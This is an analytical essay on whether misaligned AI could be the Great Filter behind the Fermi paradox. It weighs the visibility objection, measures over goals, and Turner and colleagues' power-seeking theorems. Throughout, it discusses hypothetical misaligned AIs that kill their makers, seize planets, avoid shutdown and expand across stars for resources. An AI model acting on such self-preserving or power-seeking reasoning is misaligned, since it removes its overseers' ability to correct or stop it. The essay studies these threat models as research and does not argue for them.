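# What "nearly all goals" means in the claim that misaligned AI would expand into space

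## The empty sky and the claim about nearly all goals

The claim that nearly all misaligned AIs would spread through space belongs to a debate about why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Here, a misaligned AI is one that could displace its makers and whose goals are not the ones they wanted it to have. Many writers on the subject expect such an AI to expand to other stars for their matter and energy, almost regardless of its goals, although it might stay at home. They conclude that if civilisations elsewhere had often built misaligned AIs, we would see the results by now.

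We see no sign of anyone, living or machine, using the stars on a large scale. This is stronger evidence of an empty sky than the failure of radio searches, because a civilisation using a large part of a galaxy would be much easier to detect than one with transmitters like ours, which would be hard to detect even if it were fairly close by.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle its usual form in *The Great Filter* (1998). He reasoned that because the space near us looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to "expanding lasting life". The Great Filter is his name for the obstacle, or series of obstacles, that makes it rare for dead matter to end up as a civilisation, or its machines, spreading visibly through space.

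Most of the filter may lie behind us, for instance if the origin of life was a freak event. Some of it may lie ahead, and even a little would be bad news. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, counted over 10^20 visible stars that are billions of years old. None has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds of a star producing one by a factor of at least 10^20. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is still to come, that is two powers of ten, and our own chance of spreading to the stars is one in a hundred at best.

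### AI as the filter

AI is an obvious candidate for the part of the Great Filter that may lie ahead of us. Bailey (2023) presented this idea to readers in the intelligence services in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, and the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) added numerical estimates in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*.

Garrett argues that AI can advance faster than spaceflight because it faces almost no physical constraints, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. He therefore expects a typical civilisation to build superintelligent AI while all its members still live on one planet. Rival groups may then hand their weapons over to fast automated systems and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence may come to see its makers as a nuisance and release a lethal virus. On this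 account, a technical civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years.

He puts that lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. With optimistic values for the origin of life and intelligence, about 0.01 such civilisations arise per year, so only one or two (0.01 × L) are transmitting at any one time. With so few, it is unsurprising that radio searches have not detected any.

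This explains why the makers would disappear, but not necessarily why their machines would. A nuclear war might well destroy both, but an engineered virus would kill only the makers and leave a superintelligence in control of the planet. Garrett grants that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Yet he concludes by describing calamities that end both the biological and the post-biological civilisation, and he gives no reason why the superintelligence that released the virus should perish too. This gap is serious given his own optimistic figures. If 0.01 civilisations a year had arisen for a billion years, all ten million of them would have had to end without leaving behind a machine that went on to use the stars.

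### The visibility objection

The visibility objection is the argument that misaligned AI cannot be the Great Filter, because such AIs would expand and we would see them. The filter is whatever stops dead matter from turning into something that spreads through space, and an AI that wipes out its makers and then fills the Galaxy has completed that process. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, defines the filter by what stands in the way of a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales". A civilisation of machines can be both, although Hanson's original phrase about lasting "life" might seem to exclude machines.

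Katja Grace seems to have made the point first, in 2010. In *SIA says AI is no big threat* she considered an AI that explodes in power and goes on to optimise much of the reachable universe. Our star would then have passed the entire filter. Nobody else in our part of the universe appears to have got so far, so we would be the first, and the whole strength of the filter would have to lie in steps already behind us. She concluded that an explosion of this size is less likely than it had seemed. It becomes much less likely still under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses on which more observers share one's situation. There may be many civilisations in our situation if we are not about to set off such an explosion, but only one if we are.

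In the same year Hanson credited Grace with the observation that a powerful unfriendly AI "that would make a visible mark on the universe" could not be part of a future filter. He added that we would see the paperclips, referring to the stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In 2012 he repeated the point in a parenthesis. He wrote that some disaster may well await us, but it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

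That parenthesis prompted a 2012 post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI risk. ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI, an older term for roughly what is now called misaligned AI.) Gregory Lewis wrote the post under the name Thrasymachus and later republished it on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis 2015). He described a tension between two beliefs that often went together, that the filter lies ahead of us and that AI is the main danger. The more confident you are of the first, the less you should believe the second, because the many civilisations that got as far as ours have produced no expanding AIs. And if you are sure that AI is the main danger, you should conclude that most of the filter is behind us and that civilisations like ours are very rare.

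Lewis saw that none of this makes AI safe. A planet might have a minute chance of ever producing intelligent life, and that life might have a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. The sky would then be empty because intelligent life is rare, but AI would still be the most likely cause of our extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which existed largely to work on this danger. He wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone there had always thought that unfriendly AI could not explain the filter, and that the prospect of an intelligence explosion, friendly or unfriendly, made the filter "more puzzling, not less". Another participant, who found the opposite view absurd, asked who had ever held it, and the person he asked could name no one. He thought it absurd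 because it replaces biological civilisations that all somehow converge on not colonising the Galaxy with robotic civilisations that all do the same.

### The premise about goals

AI can be the filter, then, only if practically every misaligned AI stays near its home star. The visibility objection requires enough of them to leave, and how many is enough depends on how many misaligned AIs there have been. An AI is expansionist if its goals, given the means, would lead it to take resources far beyond its home star. The objection therefore depends on a premise about the expansion share, s, which is the fraction of misaligned AIs that are expansionist.

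The early versions of the objection did not need a claim about nearly all goals, because they covered only some AIs. Grace wrote about an AI that optimises much of the reachable universe, and Hanson in 2010 about one that would make a visible mark. For AIs like these, the objection is close to true by definition. Hanson's parenthetical remark in 2012 drops the condition and covers every unfriendly super-AI. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a 2014 LessWrong post, argues from the premise that an AI "could" easily colonise the universe. That premise is only about ability, and an AI that could colonise the universe but did not want to would leave the sky unchanged.

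(Speed offers a different way round the objection, and commenters in 2012 argued about that as well. If AIs expand at almost the speed of light, the sight of them arrives only shortly before they do, so anyone still alive to look up sees an empty sky. The reply was that if such expansion were common, very few young civilisations would be left to appear this late in the history of the universe. Neither side's case turned on what the AIs want.)

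The usual grounds for thinking s is high come from a theory about goals and means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If someone saves money to buy a boat because she loves sailing, sailing is her final goal, and the money and the boat are means. Theorists usually write an agent's final goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A paperclip-maker's utility function might be the number of paperclips in existence. An AI that wants one particular building to stay up might give 1 to every outcome in which it stands and 0 to the rest. When such an agent is unsure what its actions will bring about, it takes each action in turn, multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

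Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions against change and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Even a robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and restated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will have humane goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources.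 Bostrom extended the point about resources to space, arguing that a very wide range of final goals would give a superintelligence with no rivals a reason to send self-copying probes in every direction.

Showing that a wide range of goals favour expansion does not establish what fraction of goals do. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and if any goal can accompany any level of intelligence, then goals that stop at the edge of the home planet are possible too. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a great many goals favour expansion, but a great many may also not favour it. There are infinitely many of both, so one cannot find the fraction simply by counting.

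### What a measure does

A measure is a rule that assigns weights to sets of possible goals, so that "most goals" has a definite meaning. The same set of goals can have a large weight under one measure and a small weight under another.

Suppose that every misaligned AI has a goal that confines it to within some distance of its home star, and that this limit lies somewhere between 1 and 100 light-years. The share of these AIs that would go beyond 50 light-years depends on how we assign probabilities to the limits. If we treat all distances as equally likely, the share is about 50%, because half the range lies beyond 50. We could instead treat all volumes of space as equally likely. A sphere with a radius of 50 light-years has an eighth of the volume of one with a radius of 100, so seven-eighths of the AIs, or about 87%, would go beyond 50. If we do not know even the order of magnitude of the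 limit, we might spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of distance, which makes a limit between 1 and 10 light-years as likely as one between 10 and 100. The share is then log(100/50) ÷ log(100/1), or about 15%.

These calculations are all correct. Most of the AIs go beyond 50 light-years under one weighting, fewer than half do under another, and about half do under the third. The description of the AIs gives no reason to prefer one weighting, so a reason has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the AIs got their goals.

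For real goals, there are three main candidate measures. Equal counting treats every utility function in a chosen set as equally likely, which is close to the assumptions behind a group of theorems on power-seeking. Simplicity weighting gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. The training distribution over goals weights each goal by how likely an actual training process would be to produce an AI with that goal.

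### Which goals count as expansionist

A measure assigns weights to goals, but it doesn't determine which goals would make an AI expansionist. That classification is open to dispute for goals with a natural limit, and the comments on Lewis's 2012 post include a short exchange about this.

A commenter called falenas108 pointed out that if an AI's goals do not involve acquiring resources outside its own solar system, we would see no evidence of it. The example was wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal and holds it at the maximum. It might need very little for that. (The same commenter doubted that this would save AI as the filter, since with many AIs about, even a modest chance that each one gobbles up everything in reach should have left something for us to see.)

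Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that even an AI with a bounded goal has a reason to take over the universe if it maximises its probability of success and can send out probes using few resources. Doing so would help ensure that the goal is achieved and stays achieved. For example, an AI that wants to destroy a sun might expand in case its device failed or aliens restored the star. Another commenter imagined people on Earth studying an alien probe and working out that its purpose was to return to a star that blew up ten thousand years ago and check that it had been destroyed.

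A utility function makes the disagreement precise. The AI that assigns 1 to outcomes in which its building stands and 0 to all others cannot get more than 1 from any outcome, however many stars it controls. But if it puts its chance of success at 99.9%, and a shell of defended star systems would raise that to 99.99%, then building the shell increases its expected utility, so it should build it. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that an AI that wants only to make a million paperclips can never be entirely certain that it has made them.

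Much depends on how many resources this insurance would take. Hanson thought in 1998 that self-reproducing machine intelligences that weighed less than a kilogram and could travel between the stars might be possible within a few centuries. If so, a single launch could start the whole expansion using almost none of the AI's resources. Even then, the AI must care about very small gains in the probability of success, and its goal must not count against spreading out. The probes must also make success more likely on balance, which is not obvious, since they would copy themselves for millions of years far from anyone who could correct them.

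These positions correspond to two rules for classifying a goal. Under the narrow rule, a goal is expansionist only if distant resources keep adding to its satisfaction, as they do for the AI that counts paperclips without limit. Under the broad rule, a goal is also expansionist if expansion serves only as insurance, as it may for the AI with the building. Every goal that is expansionist under the narrow rule is also expansionist under the broad one, so s is at least as large under the broad rule, whatever the measure. The size of the difference depends on how much weight the measure gives to bounded goals for which expansion is worthwhile as insurance.

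## How the share of expansionist AIs enters the Fermi calculation

Whichever rule we use to classify goals, we need to know both the expansion share s and how many misaligned AIs there have been. If one misaligned AI in a thousand is expansionist, the sky would probably be empty after three misaligned AIs, but almost certainly not after a million.

### The chance of silence

Let M be the expected number of misaligned AIs that arose close enough and early enough that an expansion would have reached us or become visible by now. For example, we could see the expansion of an AI 100 million light-years away only if it began more than 100 million years ago, because its light takes that long to arrive. Within our own Galaxy the time limit hardly matters. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time needed to spread through the Galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, while the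 Galaxy's thin disk is about 10 billion years old. Even at the slowest of these rates, an AI that arose at any point in roughly the first 99% of that history would have had time to reach us.

Suppose that misaligned AIs arise independently of each other, with a small chance at each of a great many places. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k of them is e^(−M) × M^k ÷ k!. Suppose also that each one has the same probability s of being expansionist, independently of the rest. If there are k AIs, the chance that none of them is expansionist is (1 − s)^k. To get the overall chance of silence, we multiply this by the probability of each k and add up the results:

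P(silence) = Σ [e^(−M) × M^k ÷ k!] × (1 − s)^k = e^(−M) × e^(M(1 − s)) = e^(−Ms)

A quicker derivation starts from the expected number of expansionist AIs, which is Ms. When events are independent and we expect Ms of them, the chance that none occurs is e^(−Ms). In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use the same expression to show that if we expect N detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, the chance that it has none is about e^(−N).

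The table gives the chance of silence for a few values of M and s. (It is an original calculation, as is the rest of the arithmetic in this section, except for figures that come from a named source.)

| | M = 3 | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.99 | 5% | about 10^−430 | about 10^−430,000 |
| s = 0.5 | 22% | about 10^−217 | about 10^−217,000 |
| s = 0.01 | 97% | 1 in 22,000 | about 10^−4,343 |
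| s = 0.000001 | 99.9997% | 99.9% | 37% |

When M is large, the absence of visible expansionist AIs rules out an expansion share of 1% as well as one of 99%. With a million misaligned AIs, even a 1% share would lead us to expect 10,000 expansionist ones. So the visibility objection doesn't depend on the claim that nearly all goals lead to expansion, and would hold even if only 1% did.

The claim matters a great deal when M is only a few. If M is 3, the chance of an empty sky is 5% when s is 99% and 97% when s is 1%, so an empty sky favours the lower share by a factor of about 19.

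If we call an outcome surprising when its chance is below 5%, silence is unsurprising only if the expansion share s is below about 3/M, because the chance of silence is about e^(−Ms) and e^(−3) is about 5%. (Statisticians use the same "rule of three" to bound the rate of serious side effects when a drug has caused none in its first M patients.) The limit is 0.3% for a thousand AIs and three in a million for a million AIs. Garrett's optimistic figures implied some ten million civilisations over a billion years. If each had ended with a misaligned AI in charge, s would have to be below about three in ten million.

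If M is 3 or less, this standard rules out no value of s. But for so few misaligned AIs to have arisen among some 10^20 stars, either almost no stars can have produced a civilisation able to build AI, or such civilisations must nearly always avoid building misaligned ones. Either would account for most of the filter, so misaligned AI can be the main part of it only if M is large, and then s must be tiny.

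### Why the exceptions matter

If we explain the silence of aliens by their motives, the explanation has to hold for almost every civilisation. This rule is an old one in the debate, and Michael Hart pressed it in 1975. David Brin surveyed the whole field of explanations in 1983, and Milan Ćirković has discussed the rule under the name "non-exclusivity". It is easy to think of a reason why one civilisation would stay at home, but much harder to think of one that would keep them all there for billions of years.

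Sandberg and colleagues apply the rule to self-destruction as well. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, they say, this would do little to resolve the paradox, because the remaining 1% would still be visible. They think such explanations depend on strong claims about the motives or social dynamics of all aliens, though we lack such knowledge even about our own world.

The formula exp(−Ms) is a numerical version of this rule, and 3/M is the fraction of exceptions it allows. For AI to be the filter, though, misaligned AI must destroy nearly all of the civilisations that make it, and nearly all of those AIs must then stay at home. Suppose that a thousand civilisations have arisen, that misaligned AIs destroyed 990 of them, and that none of those AIs expanded. If we expect half of the ten surviving civilisations to expand, the chance of silence is about e^(−5), or 0.7%, even though s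 is zero.

The calculation assumes that the AIs are independent. If each has its own reasons for staying at home, some will lack such a reason once there are enough of them, but adding more makes no difference if they all stay for the same reason. Sandberg and colleagues draw this distinction for failures to detect aliens, where many observations can make up for individual failures but not for a systematic one. A shared reason for AIs to stay at home would mean that s is close to zero, so the probability we give to such a reason depends on how uncertain we are about s.

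So far each civilisation has produced at most one misaligned AI. It might produce several, with different goals, and then a single expansionist among them could be enough. If there are k of them and their goals are independent, the chance that at least one is expansionist is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If s is 1%, the chance that at least one AI expands is about 10% for a group of ten misaligned AIs and 63% for a group of a hundred. A civilisation could therefore be more likely than not to produce an expanding AI even if 99% of its misaligned AIs would stay at home. If M counts the civilisations that produce such groups, we use this larger probability in the formula instead of s. For a thousand civilisations with a hundred misaligned AIs each, the limit on s falls from 0.3% to about 0.003%.

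How far this applies depends on whether the AIs have different goals and whether one of them stops the others. A hundred copies of one system with the same goal count as one AI. An AI that takes over a planet and wants to be left alone may also have good reason to stop rivals from launching probes, since a rival that expanded could later return to take its star. If it stops them, only its own goal matters, and k is 1. The larger figures require several AIs to exist, either at the same time or one after another, and an expansionist one to be free for long enough to launch probes.

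### How many misaligned AIs there have been

M is the number of civilisations in the region multiplied by the fraction of them that build an AI they lose control of. There is little evidence about that fraction. Researchers have long estimated the number of civilisations, mostly with the Drake equation, and their estimates vary enormously.

Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time. The estimates span 11 orders of magnitude, from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of the estimates are above 100. They argue that even this range is too narrow, because nearly everyone who uses the Drake equation multiplies single best guesses together, as if each factor were known for certain.

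"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an invented example to show what goes wrong when a single best guess stands in for each uncertain factor. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few low draws are enough to make the product tiny, and a calculation that uses only the middle values leaves out this possibility.

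For the real equation, they first drew each factor at random from the values that other researchers had proposed. The mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100, yet N was below 1 in 30% of cases. They then replaced those values with their own assessment of the scientific knowledge about each factor. The origin of life affects this result most, because they think its rate is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. The mean fell to 27 million and the median to 0.32. They put the chance that N is below 1 at 52%, and the chance that it is below 10^−10, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe, at nearly 38%.

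N counts only the civilisations detectable at one time, so it is not yet the number we need. We can divide it by L, their average lifetime, to get the rate at which they arise, and multiply this rate by the time available. Sandberg and colleagues do this when they model settlement of the Galaxy. The closest quantity to M in their paper is therefore (N/L)(T_MW − T), where T_MW is the effective age of the Galaxy and T is the time that settlement takes. This can be much larger than N. If civilisations last a million years on average and there is one at any given time, about 10,000 will have arisen in 10 billion years.

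These figures limit how much we can learn about s from the Galaxy's silence. There is a 38% chance that N is below 10^−10. In that case, the Galaxy should have produced at most 0.01 civilisations in its history, even if civilisations last only 100 years, the shortest lifetime that Sandberg and colleagues consider. M is then practically zero, and the Galaxy would be silent whatever the value of s. So the chance of a silent Galaxy is at least about 37% for every value of s. Since it cannot be more than 100%, a silent Galaxy cannot favour one value of s over another by more than a factor of about 2.7.

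This is consistent with the vast differences in the table, which takes M as known. Someone who is sure there have been a million misaligned AIs must conclude that hardly any of them expand, but someone who thinks there may have been none can explain the empty sky that way and barely change their estimate of s.

Sandberg and colleagues find something similar when they revise their own estimates in light of the silence. Their median for the fraction of habitable planets that develop life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which observations they use. Their median for the lifetime of civilisations falls by a factor of at most about 2. The first estimate changes more because it was much less certain to begin with. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

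Their revised estimates are not a suitable source for M. Assuming that nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy raises the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to 99.6%. But the 99.6% figure already takes the silence into account, so using it to work out what the silence implies about s would count the same evidence twice. The formula behind it also has no term for civilisations that could settle the Galaxy but prefer not to, which is the possibility at issue here.

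### What observers could expect to see

The region that M covers includes two groups of AIs. Some arose so long ago that their expansion would already have reached us. Others arose more recently or further away, so we would see their expansion before it reached us. The first group raises a problem. Observers like us arise only where no such expansion has arrived, so if one of those AIs had expanded, we would probably not be here to notice.

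The size of each group depends on how fast AIs expand. If they expand at speed v, light moves at c, and AIs arise at a steady rate in a universe that does not itself expand, the fraction of AIs in our past light cone whose expansion would not yet have reached us is 1 − (v/c)^3. This is 87.5% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine-tenths, and 0.3% at 99.9%. If M is a million and AIs expand at 99.9% of the speed of light, we could see about 3,000 of them coming. If we take our own existence for granted and count only those, the limit on s rises from three in a million to one in a thousand.

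Even at modest speeds, very few of the Galaxy's expansionist AIs would be visible to us now but yet to arrive. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light from 100,000 light-years away would arrive about 900,000 years after the first light from their expansion, a gap of roughly 0.01% of the Galaxy's history. So nearly all the evidence from the Galaxy is that nobody has overrun us, and we need to decide whether that counts.

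Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued about this question in 2012 when they disputed how fast such AIs would expand. One participant proposed 99.9% of the speed of light. At that speed, an AI crossing the whole Galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion, so he took an empty sky to be very weak evidence that such AIs are rare.

Carl Shulman replied that such expansion would leave very few civilisations to appear as late as ours. He added that this holds whether we ask how many observers have our observations or what proportion of all observers do. The proportion is also very small, because the great majority of those who saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier. The other participant accepted that on his view most young civilisations should be early ones, and asked whether we really are late.

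Shulman's argument is convincing if we treat the date at which we find ourselves as evidence. A theory that AIs would have taken almost every planet long before now then makes our situation improbable, even if nobody could be alive on a taken planet to observe it. In that case, the full exp(−Ms) applies.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that we seem to have appeared early, not late. The paper starts from the idea that evolution has to get through several very unlikely steps before it produces anything like us. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a given time rises as that time to the power n. Planets that stay habitable for very long periods are therefore by far the most likely places for advanced life, and most of their habitable time is still to come. Unless n is below 3 and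 no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains humanity's early appearance with "grabby" aliens, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent anyone like us from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours have to arise before that happens. In the paper's model, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied by the time a typical grabby civilisation appears. We see none of it because the expansion is fast. If the speed were less than about a third of the speed of light, most civilisations in our position would see enormous occupied volumes in the sky. The paper's estimate of the likely speed is over half the speed of light.

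Even if a high share of AIs would expand, we could still see no sign of them, provided that civilisations are rare enough. In the grabby civilisations model, the estimated rate is about one such civilisation per million galaxies. The model does not depend much on motives. Competition is expected to favour whichever groups expand, and even if most did not, the few that did could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

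The conclusion about speed assumes that we would recognise an occupied volume if we saw one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that we might not, because machines might expand quietly, and that the failure to find civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies does not rule this out. Hanson and colleagues allow for a version of this in which aliens change the look of their space only subtly. In that case, we can no longer estimate the speed of expansion from the empty sky, but the rest of their model still holds as long as we would notice being inside such a volume. If quiet machines would have left the Earth alone, s could be high without our knowing it.

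Hanson and colleagues also use a quantity that resembles s, supposing that one in R ordinary civilisations gives rise to a grabby one. With six hard steps, R must be over ten thousand for us to expect even one other civilisation in the whole past of our Galaxy, and over ten million for us to expect one that is active there now, if civilisations last a million years. (When one of them asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects, the median answer came to an R of about 2.5.) If most civilisations end with a misaligned AI in charge, s cannot be much larger than 1/R. So if even one other civilisation in our Galaxy has ended this way, we should expect s to be below about one in ten thousand. This limit is much stricter than 3/M for the Galaxy alone, because the model also counts surrounding galaxies from which an expansion could have reached us.

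Katja Grace's anthropic argument favours a large R and a small s. In *SIA doomsday* (2010) she applied the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our position, to the Great Filter. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter lies ahead of us than if it lies behind, so we should expect it to lie ahead.

If a fixed fraction of the civilisations that reach our stage go on to build misaligned AIs, the number of civilisations that reach our stage is proportional to M. The assumption therefore multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by M, and the combined weight, M × exp(−Ms), is highest when M equals 1/s. The favoured number of misaligned AIs in our region is about one if nearly all of them expand, and about a million if one in a million does. According to a comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, the assumption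 generally favours roughly the largest number of civilisations that does not make the empty sky too unlikely.

If we began by treating every order of magnitude of M as equally likely, up to well beyond a million, the self-indication assumption would favour an expansion share s of one in a million over one of 99% by a factor of about a million. Without the assumption, the factor for our Galaxy was at most 2.7 on the figures of Sandberg and colleagues. That factor was small because there might be an early filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that the assumption gives us overwhelming reason to reject very large early filters.

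Whether to accept the assumption is disputed. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared three popular principles for reasoning about one's own position, of which at most one can be correct. All three implied that the risk of human extinction is higher than we would otherwise think, although one of them, the self-sampling assumption, gave different results for some parameters. But the higher risk need not come from AI, and if it does, most of the AIs that cause extinction must be ones that do not expand into space.

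## The case from counting every goal equally

The claim that nearly all goals lead to expansion is strongest if we count every goal equally. Equal counting is meant to represent ignorance, not to predict that engineers will pick an AI's goals at random. If we know nothing about what an AI wants, we have no grounds for thinking that it prefers any one outcome to any other.

### Counting outcomes

Suppose an AI can either switch itself off for good, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose whichever of n other outcomes it likes best. We don't know its utility function, so we draw a utility for each of the n + 1 outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one outcome is best, and each outcome is equally likely to be that one. Staying on is better unless the best outcome is the one in which the AI is off, so the probability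 that staying on is better is n/(n + 1).

That is 50% if n is 1, 90% if n is 9 and 99.9% if n is 999. The distribution can have any shape, because only the order of the numbers matters. The AI need not value survival or power for its own sake. Staying on is usually better because most of the outcomes that might be its favourite are possible only if it stays on.

The same reasoning gives a very high expansion share. Suppose an AI can put its home system into any of ten conditions, including the one it would be in if left alone, and could do the same with each of k other stars if it went there. An outcome is a full list of the conditions of all the stars. There are 10^(k+1) outcomes, and the AI can bring about only ten of them without leaving home. If we draw the utilities independently, the chance that its favourite outcome is one of those ten is 10^−k. With ten other stars in reach, one AI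 in ten billion would stay at home. (This calculation and the others in this section without a named source are original.) The expansion share s is then practically 1, even under the narrow rule, because the AI goes to the other stars for what it wants to do there, not as insurance.

This case depends almost entirely on drawing each outcome's utility independently. An AI that cares only about one building gives the same utility to all outcomes in which the building stands, whatever happens to the stars. Independent draws from a continuous distribution practically never give two outcomes the same utility, so nearly all the resulting AIs care about the exact condition of every star within reach.

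### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of counting into theorems about agents that act over many steps. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. It has a finite number of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, gives each state a number that the agent collects at each step it spends there.

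The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count for the agent. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, so a reward three steps away counts for an eighth if γ is 0.5 and about 97% if γ is 0.99. In the limiting case where γ is 1, only the average reward per step over the long run matters. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more.

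The main example has eight states. From the starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can settle in either inner state on the right but only one on the left, where it has to alternate between the two to keep visiting the other. Shutdown is a single state that the agent never leaves.

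The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, with the states renamed. The right-hand room also offers an extra possibility, because the agent can settle in either of that room's inner states. Turner and colleagues say that the set of options on the right contains a copy of the set on the left.

If any reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right better. After the swap, the agent can earn at least as much on the right as it could on the left before, and at most as much on the left as it could on the right before. Swapping again restores the original function, so each reward function that favours left is paired with a different one that favours right. Some functions that favour right have no partner that favours left, because of the extra possibility.

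A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states. Eight different rewards can be assigned to eight states in 40,320 ways. When Turner and colleagues write that right is better for "most" reward functions, they mean that for every reward function, at least as many permutations make right strictly better as make left strictly better. They compare this to a vote in which each permutation has one ballot and right can't lose.

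Right and left can tie, however. Suppose that one of the eight states has a reward of 1, the rest have 0, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Right and left are each best in two cases, when the reward is in one of the inner states of the room on that side. Shutdown is best in one case. In the other three, the reward is at the starting point or in an entrance, where the agent can't stay, so all the choices are equally good.

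Right does better with more varied rewards. If we draw all eight rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, right is best about 47% of the time, left 29% and shutdown 24%. Right is best more often than either alternative, but for fewer than half of the goals. "Most" in the theorem always refers to a comparison between two options.

The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which we can permute in the same way, and it does not assume one fixed prior over goals. If a distribution treats every state alike, as independent draws do, permuting it changes nothing, so right is at least as likely as left to be the best choice under that distribution. If a distribution favours particular states, the theorem compares only its permuted versions and leaves open which choice is likelier to be best under the distribution itself. For example, someone who knows that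 an agent wants to settle in the left-hand room should predict that it will go left. Turner and colleagues note that counting each permutation equally is itself a choice of measure, and that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice.

They define the power of a state as the average of what an optimal agent could achieve from there, taken over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

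Here s is a state (not the expansion share), V* is the largest discounted total the agent can earn from that state, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. An inner state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

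This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for them.

The results about shutdown need the fewest conditions. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run tends not to end up in any one state if it could settle in several others. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state, so the agent tends to avoid it. Suppose that going left in the video game Pac-Man means being eaten by a ghost. Going elsewhere keeps thousands of long-run patterns of play open, so most reward functions favour it, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

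These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments the agent can fully observe. Turner has since extended them to other kinds of utility function. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AIs would seek power.

### From open options to other stars

To apply the theorems to space, we could treat each state as an arrangement of a galaxy. The left-hand room would correspond to a future in the home star system, and the right-hand room to a future spread over many stars. An AI with many star systems can do what it could do with one and much more, so the larger future plausibly contains a copy of the smaller one.

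But an AI that stays at home this century can still leave in the next, unlike an agent that goes left, which can never enter the right-hand room. If the AI only needs to keep its options open, it should stay switched on, maintain its launch site and stop rivals from getting ahead of it, but it doesn't have to launch anything.

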